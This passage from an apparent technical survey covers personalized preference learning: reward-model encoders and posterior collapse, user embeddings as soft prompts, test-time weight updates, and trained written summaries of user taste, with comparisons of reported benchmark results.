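
To check whether an encoder has collapsed, Kim and Kim exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons. This creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste. A working encoder should give the two users different distributions. (The same reversal can test a language model that reads a user's earlier choices in its prompt.)

On Pets, reversing a user's choices changed neither the means nor the variances when the encoder used the 8B version of the language model Llama 3, so the encoder had collapsed. With the 3B version, the means changed sign while the variances stayed the same. The 3B result makes sense because reversing someone's choices reverses the direction of their taste but not the amount of evidence about it. Reversing every choice also reverses the sign of the best-fitting weights in reward-feature models.

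Kim and Kim also count active dimensions, the numbers in z whose means vary across test users by more than a small threshold. If there are none, the encoder has collapsed, but a high count does not show that personalization works. On UF-P with two types and a β of 0.000003, about 90% of the older method's dimensions were active, yet its accuracy matched the uniform model's. The means can vary for reasons unrelated to taste, such as the topics of the questions a user happened to answer. The swap test is more specific because it leaves the topics unchanged.

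### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy builds the pattern from the swap test into training. It has three parts.

The first is an extra loss. Let μ and ℓ be the encoder's means and log-variances for a user, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the swapped user. The loss is

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and η is 0.1. If the swap changes nothing, the first part is 1. If it turns the means around completely, the first part is 0. The second part penalizes any change in the direction of the log-variances.

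The second part of the remedy is a flow, a series of reversible steps that reshape the encoder's bell curve. A single bell curve has one peak, so it cannot represent a user who is probably either A or B but not something in between. Each step of the flow scales and shifts z, guided by an additional vector c from the encoder. To keep direction and background apart, the method splits c using its counterpart c′ for the swapped user:

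c_d = ½(c − c′) and c_s = ½(c + c′)

If c is (3, 1) and c′ is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). For the swapped user, c_d becomes (−2, 0) and c_s stays the same. The flow uses c_d only for the shift and c_s only for the scale, so information about which way the user leans can't leak into the scale.

The third part is a decoder that adjusts how much z affects the reward. The older decoder attaches z to the response's embedding. The new one uses z to compute a scaling factor and an offset for each number in the embedding, so z can change the reward a lot for one user and very little for another. Kim and Kim say that z has less effect when the user's taste is uncertain. But the decoder receives only a sampled z, not its variance, so it can respond to uncertainty only to the extent that the sample reflects it.

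The table compares accuracy, with β set to 0.000003 for UF-P.

| | Uniform model | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B model | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8B model | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UF-P two types, 3B model | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P two types, 8B model | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UF-P four types, 3B model | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
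| UF-P four types, 8B model | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four user types, the older method had no active dimensions with either model at any of the three values of β, while 77% to 96% of the new method's dimensions were active. The new method's accuracy may be close to the limit for such data, because a separate reward model for each of the four types reached only 61.5% on the similar version of UF-P that Choi and colleagues built.

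The second suggested cause explains the older method's failure on Pets with the 8B model less well. The older method scored 75.3% there, while the uniform model, using the text alone, scored only 60.7%, so z probably still carried some information in those runs.

Kim and Kim also tested the three parts of the remedy separately, on four types with the 8B model.

| Parts added to the older method | Accuracy | Active dimensions |
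|---|---|---|
| Swap loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| New decoder | 57.0% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Swap loss and new decoder | 56.9% | 0% |
| Swap loss and flow | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and new decoder | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The flow is essential, but it needs only one of the other two parts. The swap loss, which gives the method its name, did not prevent collapse without the flow. The swap loss helped more with the 3B model, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. With both models, an ordinary flow that does not split c scored about two points lower than the split version. The full method added less than 2% to the training time.

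The gains shrink when users make few choices. With only two to four comparisons per user, swap-guided preference learning scored 58.1% on four types, against 56.9% for the uniform model. All test users belonged to types in the training data, so these experiments do not show how the encoder would place someone with a new kind of taste.

The swap loss also doesn't make training reliable in general. Xu and colleagues use it, yet six of the 15 runs in their search for good settings collapsed. They chose a 32-number z because all three runs with that size worked, although the best single run used 16 numbers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that the original encoder also failed in two simulated control tasks, where it produced invalid numbers instead of means. This is a numerical failure rather than the decoder ignoring a valid z, although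 the paper calls it posterior collapse too.

### Can one vector hold a person's taste?

Kim and Kim cite *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) for the objection that rich textual preferences are very hard to compress into a single vector. The abstract of a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, raises a similar difficulty with variational preference learning. Two of Nam's co-authors helped create that method, and in the original paper they and their colleagues took the opposite view, that a vector can hold a user's preferences without making the reward model worse.

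The collapse on UF-P is weak evidence for the objection. Telling four types apart takes only two bits of information, and Kim and Kim's z has 1,024 numbers. Their remedy succeeded with a vector of the same size, so the older method failed because of its training, not its vector size. Because four types require so little information, success on them is also weak evidence that a vector can hold a real person's taste.

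Tests with more varied users give mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, variational preference learning scored lower than a uniform model on unseen users in every dataset, by 3.6 points on the most varied PersonalLLM users, 1.4 points on PRISM, and 1.5 to 3.7 points on TL;DR. Collapse alone would only make it match the uniform model, so something else must also have gone wrong. In Choi and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, which leaves out pairs on which everyone agrees, variational preference learning beat the uniform model by eight points.

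Lee and colleagues' own method also compresses a user's comparisons into a distribution over one vector, and it beat the uniform model on all three datasets. One difference is that its prior is a mixture of the curves that represent the learned tastes, rather than a single bell curve. The mixture pulls each user towards tastes that occur in the population. Replacing it with a single bell curve lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM, averaged over seen and unseen users. The design of the encoder and its prior therefore seems to matter more on these datasets than the decision to use a vector.

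Xu and colleagues make the most direct comparison between a vector and the original evidence. They gave Llama 3 8B a person's survey answers either as text in the prompt or as a 32-number vector that alters the model's internal activations, and asked it to predict the person's other answers. On the World Values Survey, the vector gave 2.6 points higher accuracy overall and about the same accuracy on questions that divide people. On PrimeX, the two were about equally accurate. The setup favored the vector, because the researchers trained a network to use it but only recalibrated the model's probabilities for the prompt. A stronger language model might also make better use of the text.

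Survey answers are also easy to compress, because each is a choice between a few fixed statements and people's answers to different questions are often related. A long history of conversations can contain exceptions and reasons that no set of choices captures. None of these experiments measures how much of this information an encoder would lose. For such histories, Nam and colleagues propose a written summary instead of a vector.

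## User embeddings as prompts for a language model

A personalized reward model scores the answers that a generator writes. Some methods skip the scoring and give the generator a user's embedding as part of its input.

### Vectors in place of words

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Later steps use only these vectors, so the model can also take vectors that don't stand for real words. A soft prompt is a short series of such vectors that developers put in front of the input. Gradient descent adjusts them to make the desired output more probable, and the model's own weights can stay frozen. In the original technique, from 2021, one soft prompt serves everyone who uses the model for a given task. If each user has a different soft prompt, the same question can produce a different answer for each person.

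A user's history can also go in the prompt as text, but long histories take a lot of computation. Attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to each other, compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the work in that step. *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, Google Research, January 2024) reports that a list of 50 films with descriptions comes to nearly 16,000 tokens. Its User Embedding Module reduces each film to a single vector.

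### Film histories as soft prompts

The module works in three steps.

1. An existing text encoder turns three texts about each film into vectors: its title and genres, the user's star rating, and a description. Joined end to end, they form one long vector per film.
2. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads all the film vectors together. It outputs one soft-prompt vector per film, in the size that the language model expects.
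3. The language model receives 20 vectors that are the same for all users, then the user's film vectors, then the instruction in words.

Training adjusts the module and the language model together. The task uses MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and the model must predict which genres a user prefers. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted genres that are correct, with recall, the share of correct genres that the model predicts. A perfect score is 1.

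| | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 films as text | 0.273 | 0.261 |
| 5 films as vectors | 0.252 | 0.215 |
| 50 films as vectors | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| 100 films as vectors | 0.404 | 0.444 |
| 50 films as text, LongT5 | 0.529 | 0.557 |

Text did better than vectors when both used the same five films. Vectors did better overall only because they allowed more films to be included. The paper reports gains over text of up to 0.21 and 0.25 for the two model sizes, but the largest gains over the five-film text models in its results are 0.13 and 0.18. The higher figures match the gains over a simple baseline that scored 0.192 by naming each user's three most frequent genres.

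LongT5, a language model designed for long inputs, clearly outperformed the vectors when given 50 films as text. It took about four times as long to train and needed more hardware, so the case for the module depends on saving compute as much as on quality.

*PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) kept the task but switched to the smallest version of PaLM 2, a newer Google language model. It also compared three ways of turning film vectors into a soft prompt. A simple network that converts each film separately scored 0.569 with 50 films, a transformer that reads them together scored 0.545, and a network that compresses them into 20 vectors scored 0.371. The first design still scored 0.541 with the language model's weights frozen, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on changing them. The improvement over the User Embedding Module probably comes mainly from the newer language model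 and longer training, because the transformer version, which is closest to the original design, improved almost as much.

PERSOMA's input for 50 films was about 130 tokens long, counting each vector as one token. This is 123 times shorter than the text version and requires about 15,000 times fewer comparisons between tokens. The total saving in computation is smaller, because other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length. Text still did better when it fit in the model's input. With each user's 10 most recent films, a PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on text scored 0.335, against 0.316 for PERSOMA. With 10 films drawn at random, the scores were 0.388 and 0.320.

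### Learning the user and the language model together

Both Google systems learn to state a user's taste in films. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train soft prompts on comparisons and use them to write answers that a user will like. They call this personalized RLHF.

It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. In the personalized version, the reward of answer y for user u is implicit in the ratio

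r_u(x, y) = β log(π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the personalized model writes y, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β controls how far π may differ from π₀. These rewards go into the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 0.5 and, for one user, the personalized model is twice as likely as the frozen copy to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the rewards are 0.35 and −0.35. This implies a 67% chance that the user prefers the chosen answer.

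Each user's soft prompt is the sum of a generic prompt e₀, common to everyone, and a personal offset. In another version, it is a weighted combination of K prompts that all users share, much like PAL's prototypes. The loss uses every comparison twice:

loss = −α log σ(gap with the user's prompt) − (1 − α) log σ(gap with e₀)

The gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The first term trains the model on this user's preferences. The second trains the generic prompt on everyone's choices, as in ordinary DPO, and α balances the two terms.

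For a new user, the model uses the generic prompt and any text the service has about the person, such as survey answers. Unlike a reward-feature model, it can't use the person's choices until further training gives them an offset.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on ten TL;DR workers, after replacing their choices with a rule under which seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behavior because an empty summary is the shortest possible. But people who like short summaries don't want empty ones, so the result also shows a risk of training on comparisons alone.

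In the second test, GPT-4 played six users with preferences such as concise or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and it preferred the personalized model's to those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time. It preferred them to answers from the original model, with the user's preference stated in the prompt, 70% of the time. The original model wasn't trained on these comparisons, though, so the 70% result doesn't show that vectors convey a preference better than words do.

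The third test used PRISM and gave both the personalized model and ordinary DPO the participants' survey answers. GPT-4o, playing each participant, favored the personalized models in 62% to 66% of 76 conversation turns. This is weaker evidence than it looks because ties counted as wins for both sides, which puts the break-even point above 50%, and the margin of error for so few turns is about ±11 percentage points. Half of the 20 participants were unseen users, for whom the model had only the generic prompt and the survey text. A version without the survey text won 51% of the time on the same participants and 65% on a larger sample of 70.

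### Placing a new user from a few examples

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes LatentPersonal, which can serve unseen users without further training. It uses an encoder like that of variational preference learning, but the encoder's output controls the generator instead of a reward model. The encoder takes a few of a user's earlier exchanges, each a prompt and the response that suited the user, and estimates a vector z of 16 numbers. During training, the system infers z from some of a user's exchanges and learns to write the responses in others.

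The vector can act on a soft prompt or on LoRA matrices. In the first case, all users share m prompt vectors, and z scales each one:

P_u = [z₁p₁, z₂p₂, …, z_m p_m]

A user with z = (2, 0) gets the first vector at double strength and none of the second. In the LoRA version, z scales the components of the change to each weight matrix:

ΔW_u = B diag(z) A

All users share the two thin matrices, A and B, so only 16 numbers are specific to each user. On one GPU, computing those 16 numbers took 0.02 seconds for one example and 0.07 seconds for eight, compared with about 0.37 seconds to fine-tune LoRA matrices for the user.

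The main tests used the LoRA version with Llama 3.1 8B on users who were not in the training data. A language model rated how well the content of each response suited the user on a scale from 1 to 10. The table compares LatentPersonal with an untrained model given the same examples as text in its prompt. HiCUPID and PersonaMem are collections of conversations for testing personal assistants.

| | Text, 1 example | LatentPersonal, 1 example | Text, 16 examples | LatentPersonal, 16 examples |
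|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.85 | 5.95 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| PersonaMem | 4.87 | 6.14 | 7.32 | 6.64 |
| PRISM | 4.11 | 4.28 | 6.56 | 6.12 |

With one example, LatentPersonal did much better than text on two collections, but on PRISM, where the users are real people, the difference was within the margin of error. With 16 examples, text matched or beat LatentPersonal. When Qwen2.5 7B replaced Llama, the two methods were level on HiCUPID and PRISM at 16 examples, and LatentPersonal was slightly ahead on PersonaMem.

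Much of the one-example advantage has little to do with the individual user. On HiCUPID, the untrained model scored 3.57 without any examples. Ordinary LoRA training on other users' data raised this to 5.38 without using any information about the individual, and LatentPersonal's vector raised it to 5.95. The vector carries personal information, because the score fell to 5.48 when it was replaced with another user's vector and to 5.64 with the average user's.

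The soft-prompt version was weaker. With one example it scored 5.76, compared with 5.54 for a soft prompt fitted to that user alone. With eight examples it scored 5.94 and the fitted prompt scored 6.05.

### Embeddings against text

*UQABench* (2025) compares vectors with text more directly, using 7,192 questions about people's shopping histories. With a user's last 50 interactions as text, the language model scored 59.3 and read about 2,500 tokens per question. With the best standard embedding, it scored 53.9 and read 133. The vectors did nearly as well as text on long-term interests (75 against 79) but much worse on recent ones (64 against 90). Enlarging the encoder to 1.2 billion parameters raised the overall score to 64.9, above the score with text. However, the encoders could read up to 512 interactions, while the text covered only 50, so this doesn't show that a vector holds more information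 than the text it replaces.

Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, found a similar weakness on details. Their system stores a small matrix for each user and computes a new soft prompt from it for every question. On PersonaMem histories of about 32,000 tokens, it answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 53.3% for a model that read the full text. The two were almost equally accurate on questions about why a user's preferences had changed, but the soft prompts were 11 points behind on recalling facts. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, the soft prompts scored 33% and the full-text model scored 71%. On PersonaMem histories of 128,000 tokens, the full-text model's accuracy fell below that of the soft prompts.

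Vectors did best in a study of users with long records. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a soft prompt for each user and adds a second one computed from the parts of the user's history relevant to the question. This method beat both retrieved history and written profiles on all six tasks tested from LaMP, a benchmark that includes tagging films and writing headlines as a particular user would. On film tagging, its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with at most 59.8% for the text methods. Part of the gain came from an extra round of LoRA training that taught the language model to use the vectors, but accuracy was still 70.2% without it. The gain on headlines was much smaller. A new user needs a trained prompt before getting the full benefit.

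A language model can also use user embeddings together with retrieved text. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), embeddings alone raised the word overlap between generated text and the user's own writing about books from 0.291 to at most 0.302, while combining them with retrieved text raised it to 0.360.

### What developers and users give up

Without a separate reward model, developers have no per-user score to check before they train the generator or to use for choosing among answers from other language models. Personalized RLHF has an implicit reward, the ratio in its loss, but computing it requires both the personalized generator and the frozen copy. The User Embedding Module and LatentPersonal have no implicit reward because they learn from target outputs instead of comparisons.

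Users can't read a soft prompt either. Its vectors need not match any words, so if the system wrongly concludes that a user likes long answers, the user can't see the mistake or correct it. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe user embeddings as strong for ranking items but a black box, and train a model to write readable profiles instead. Das and colleagues call their stored matrices interpretable, but knowing roughly what part of a matrix does doesn't let a user edit it as easily as a sentence.

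The vectors also work only with the language model they were trained for. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and even at the same length the numbers would mean something else. After a model upgrade, a service with an encoder must retrain the encoder and recompute every user's vector from stored history. A service that learned a separate prompt for each user must retrain every prompt, so it has to keep the original choices even though the vectors were supposed to replace them.

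## Reading preferences from text histories and written summaries

A service that keeps a user's original choices can also show them to the reward model as text. The simplest way is to put a few past comparisons in the prompt, followed by the response to score. In this approach, called in-context learning, the model must infer the user's taste from the prompt, without any change to its weights. The model needs no fitting for a new user, and new choices take effect immediately. Barreto and colleagues prompted language models this way and found that they performed near chance, but the models had no training for the task.

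### Reversing the labels

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that were given four of a user's past comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses labeled. They used two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and simulated users from UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. Including the past comparisons raised accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48.4% to 97.1% with Qwen and from 49.6% to 99.8% with Llama.

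The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of the past comparisons and left the text unchanged. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fits the new labels would prefer the other response, so a model that had learned to use the labels should change its prediction. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that were correct before the swap stayed the same.

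Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user answered earlier. This could happen in UF-P-2, where each pair appears twice in the training data, once for each user and with opposite choices. A model can't predict the choice by memorizing the pair alone, but each copy comes with its own four past comparisons, drawn from a pool of 100. There are about 3.9 million ways to draw four, so the questions can identify the copy. The model can then memorize which answer goes with each set of questions and learn nothing about the user. This would explain why accuracy on new pairs was only 53.3% with Qwen and 51.9% with Llama.

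Telling the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The share of predictions that changed after a swap rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4. The test shows that high training accuracy does not prove a model has learned to use a person's choices. Both models are tiny by current standards, so large models may not have the same problem.

### Writing each comparison into the weights

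The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which turns each past comparison into a small change to the reward model's weights. Every layer of a language model contains a step that multiplies a vector k by a matrix W. In every sixth layer, P-TTT gives each user a personal version of this matrix. The model reads the two responses of a past comparison separately and records k at the last token of each, where it has the whole response behind it. The update is

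W_new = W + ηv(k⁺)ᵀ − ηv(k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ belongs to the chosen response, k⁻ belongs to the rejected one, and η is the step size, set to 0.5. The vector v is the same for all users. It is computed by applying a learned matrix to the weights of the model's final step, which turns an internal vector into a reward. Moving a layer's output along v should therefore raise the reward. The ᵀ turns a column vector into a row, so v(k⁺)ᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W.

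For a new response with vector k, the update changes the layer's output by

η(⟨k⁺, k⟩ − ⟨k⁻, k⟩)v

Suppose k⁺ is (1, 0), k⁻ is (0, 1) and the new response has k = (0.8, 0.1). The new response resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, so the output moves by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35 times v. If the labels are reversed, the output moves by −0.35 times v.

The update is one step of gradient descent on ⟨Wk⁻, v⟩ − ⟨Wk⁺, v⟩, which is low when the chosen response points further along v than the rejected one. This expression is linear in W, so its gradient doesn't depend on W and has the simple form above. The system can therefore apply the update while reading the comparisons, without backpropagation, the compute-intensive backward pass that ordinary training needs. The network is trained in the ordinary way beforehand, using the Bradley-Terry loss on predictions made after such updates,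 so it learns vectors k for which the updates lead to accurate predictions.

For a single layer, this is close to a reward-feature model. The numbers in k act as the features, and the sum of the past differences k⁺ − k⁻ acts as the personal weights. P-TTT sets these weights in one pass instead of fitting them. Reversing every label reverses the sign of the weights, and Wang and colleagues prove that this exactly reverses their effect on any new prediction. In the full network, 77.8% of predictions changed in the label-swapping test, compared with 14.05% for in-context learning.

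The table gives accuracy with Qwen on new pairs.

| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.16% | 57.73% | 50.07% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 52.68% | 58.80% | 50.18% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
| P-TTT | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

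The largest lead over the next-best method is 5.85 points, on UF-P-2, where meta reward modeling came second. The lead averages 3.94 points across the three datasets and both language models. However, some competing methods scored much lower here than in their own papers. Variational preference learning scored 50.2% on UF-P-2, which is what posterior collapse would produce, while Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8%. The simulated users also never contradict themselves, which suits a method that adds up past choices.

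P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning because it doesn't reprocess the past comparisons each time. Also including them in the prompt hardly changed accuracy.

### Training a summarizer on its usefulness

Another option is to replace the history with a short description of the user. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PLUS. The paper is the later version of the one Kim and Kim cite against single vectors. A language model, the summarizer, writes the description, which the reward model takes as input for scoring.

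An ordinary summary often records what a user talked about rather than what the user likes. In PLUS, a good summary helps the reward model predict the user's choices. Training repeats four steps.

1. The summarizer reads a few of a user's past comparisons and writes a summary z of under 50 words, or under 100 for PRISM.
2. The reward model reads z together with another prompt, then scores the response that the user chose there and the one that the user rejected.
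3. The summarizer receives the reward log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)). A reinforcement learning algorithm makes summaries that earn high rewards more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the same summaries and comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The summarizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients from the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss cannot pass back through the summarizer's choice of words. The summarizer's reward is the negative of that loss.

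*RLPF* had already trained a summarizer on how well a fixed model could predict behavior from its summaries. PLUS trains the reward model as well as the summarizer. On UF-P-2, training only the summarizer gave scores between 42% and 53%. Training only the reward model gave about 60%, even when GPT-4o wrote the summaries, and training both gave 69%.

The table gives results with a 0.5B reward model and a 3B summarizer. The last column shows results on users who prefer birds or rabbits, for models trained on users who prefer dogs or cats.

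| | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | Birds or rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| True preference in the prompt | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

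The summaries worked as well as a plain statement of the user's true preference on UF-P-2, but fell more than eight points short of it on UF-P-4. The birds-or-rabbits result suggests that the summarizer learned a general way to describe a taste, though its lead over the untrained summarizer is within the variation between runs. The perfect scores on Pets show that even a very small model can use past comparisons in its prompt when the taste is obvious.

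PLUS did much worse in tests by Wang and colleagues, scoring 51.8% on UF-P-2 compared with 49.9% for the uniform model. The two versions of UF-P-2 differ, since a uniform model scored 58% on the one Nam and colleagues used, but PLUS's gain over the uniform model also shrank from eleven points to two.

PLUS still scored 68.3% on UF-P-2 when given only the responses a user had liked, without the rejected ones. This matters in practice because most chatbot users see one answer at a time.

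Results with real people are weaker. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants. On new conversations by the same people, PLUS scored 62.9% and the uniform model 59.8%, a gap close to the margin of error for about 1,000 test pairs. On 308 unseen participants, the uniform model did better, scoring 62.9% to PLUS's 59.7%. Summaries from the untrained summarizer gave 62.3% on these unseen participants, so training the summarizer seems to have helped only with people in the training data. A reward model given the participants' own ratings of what matters to them also scored 62.3%.

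The researchers also gave the summaries to larger models. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting unseen participants' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, while the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summaries. When GPT-4o used a summary to write answers, an automatic judge preferred them to its usual answers 72% of the time. But the judge, the reward model that read participants' ratings, predicts real choices only 62.3% of the time. The researchers also didn't compare these answers with ones written from somebody else's summary, and several of the published summaries describe a liking for detailed, balanced answers, which many people share.

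### Guessing reasons and checking them

PLUS has to train on many users before it can write a useful summary. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an existing language model, the user's own comparisons, and one persona-writing instruction tuned beforehand on other users.

1. The language model sees a past prompt and its two responses, guesses which one the user chose, and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards explanations that go with a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices by the same user, which it has held back for checking.
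2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of what the user values.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the model repeats the procedure to find the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

The resulting prompt contains the persona and the examples. The check in the first step guards only weakly against invented reasons, because users in these tests often had just 5 to 15 comparisons. If SynthesizeMe holds back three of them, explanations with no predictive value still get all three right one time in eight, and at least one of ten independent sets would do so 74% of the time. Discarding wrong guesses also tends to remove the surprising choices, which reveal the most about a person. At that stage the model has no information about the user, so the choices it guesses correctly tend to be ones that anyone might make.

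Ryan and colleagues tested the method on data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM participants, keeping only prompts that seemed to invite personal answers and response pairs on which five language models disagreed. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
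| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Uniform reward model, fine-tuned | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The examples account for all of the gain with this model. The persona alone did slightly worse than no personal information. It helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more, raising accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%. A uniform reward model fine-tuned on choices from the same two sources beat every prompted version by a wide margin, and adding personas to it made no clear difference. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison from a Chatbot Arena user.

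### Reward models that reason before scoring

The reward models described so far output a number directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment and then includes its scores in the same text. This lets it apply different standards to different requests.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, train such a model to write a persona for the situation, derive a rubric of weighted criteria from that persona, and score each response against the rubric. For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the rubric dropped creativity and gave 15 points to openness to philosophical discussion. Each score is still a weighted sum, but the model chooses new criteria and weights for each question.

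Training has three stages.

1. In supervised fine-tuning, P-GenRM learns to imitate assessments written by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, after filtering. The prompts include the user's past choices and stated preferences.
2. In reinforcement learning, the stated preferences are missing from the prompt and the model has to infer them from past choices. It earns 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher, plus up to 0.5 points if a judging model finds that its assessment covers the user's preferences. Badly formatted output costs 0.1 points.
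3. In the last stage, the share of hard comparisons gradually increases, and only the correct choice earns points.

With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.4% before training to 66.8% after the first stage, 71.1% after the second and 72.7% after the third. On PRISM it rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, then 63.8% and 65.3%, with the second stage adding more than the first.

Because the assessments vary from one attempt to the next, P-GenRM can write several and average their scores. It can also borrow from similar users. Before deployment, the system computes an embedding of each user's written preference analysis and sorts these embeddings into 50 groups. It then adjusts the center of each group so that it helps predict the choices of the group's members. At test time, the system finds the user's group and picks the n most similar users. P-GenRM scores the same responses again from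 each of their histories. If s_j is the score from the user's own j-th assessment and t_k is the score based on similar user k, the final score is

(1/m) Σ s_j + (1/n) Σ t_k

where m is the number of the user's own assessments. The two averages count equally, however many assessments each contains. Unlike CoPL, this method doesn't require users to have judged the same responses.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
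|---|---|---|
| Uniform reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 own assessments | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own assessments | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Using 32 of a user's own assessments provides most of the extra accuracy without borrowing from other users. It does almost as well as the best mixture, and the difference is well within the error. Borrowing from eight users saves some computation, but borrowing from 16 cancels the benefit.

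P-GenRM beats the uniform model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 points on PRISM, even with one assessment. How much of this comes from personalization is unclear, because the comparison doesn't include a uniform model trained to reason in the same way. Accuracy also depends on the number of past comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With fewer than three comparisons, a service would do better with the uniform model.

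*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to writing style. The model reads one text by a person, reasons about its tone and phrasing, and scores how well each of two new texts matches it. In each training pair, the preferred text is another text by the same author or a version with a few synonyms swapped in, and the rejected text comes from a different author or a language model. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 7B version chose correctly in 93.8% of pairs of news articles, 94.6% of pairs in a mixed collection of emails, essays and other texts, and 92.3% of pairs in genres missing from its training data. Without this training, the same language model scored between 72% and 78%, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored about 94%. The standard tests covered only five authors, and they measure whether a text sounds like its author, not what that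 person likes to read. PIGReward, a reward model for images, also reasons before it scores.

### Text compared with vectors

Users can read a summary but not a soft prompt. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries but did not test this. An edit helps only if the reward model responds to the changed words. The label-swapping results are a reason to check that it does, for example by changing "cats" to "dogs" in a summary and seeing whether the scores change to match.

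Text also moves between models more easily than soft prompts or P-TTT's weight changes, which work only in the network that produced them. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main argument for written summaries and reports that those from its 8B model carried over to other tasks and model families. *POPI* (2025) reports the same for commercial models available only through an API. With SynthesizeMe, prompts built by Llama 3.2 3B improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. But a summary may still add little to what another model could guess without it, as with GPT-4.1 on unseen PRISM participants.

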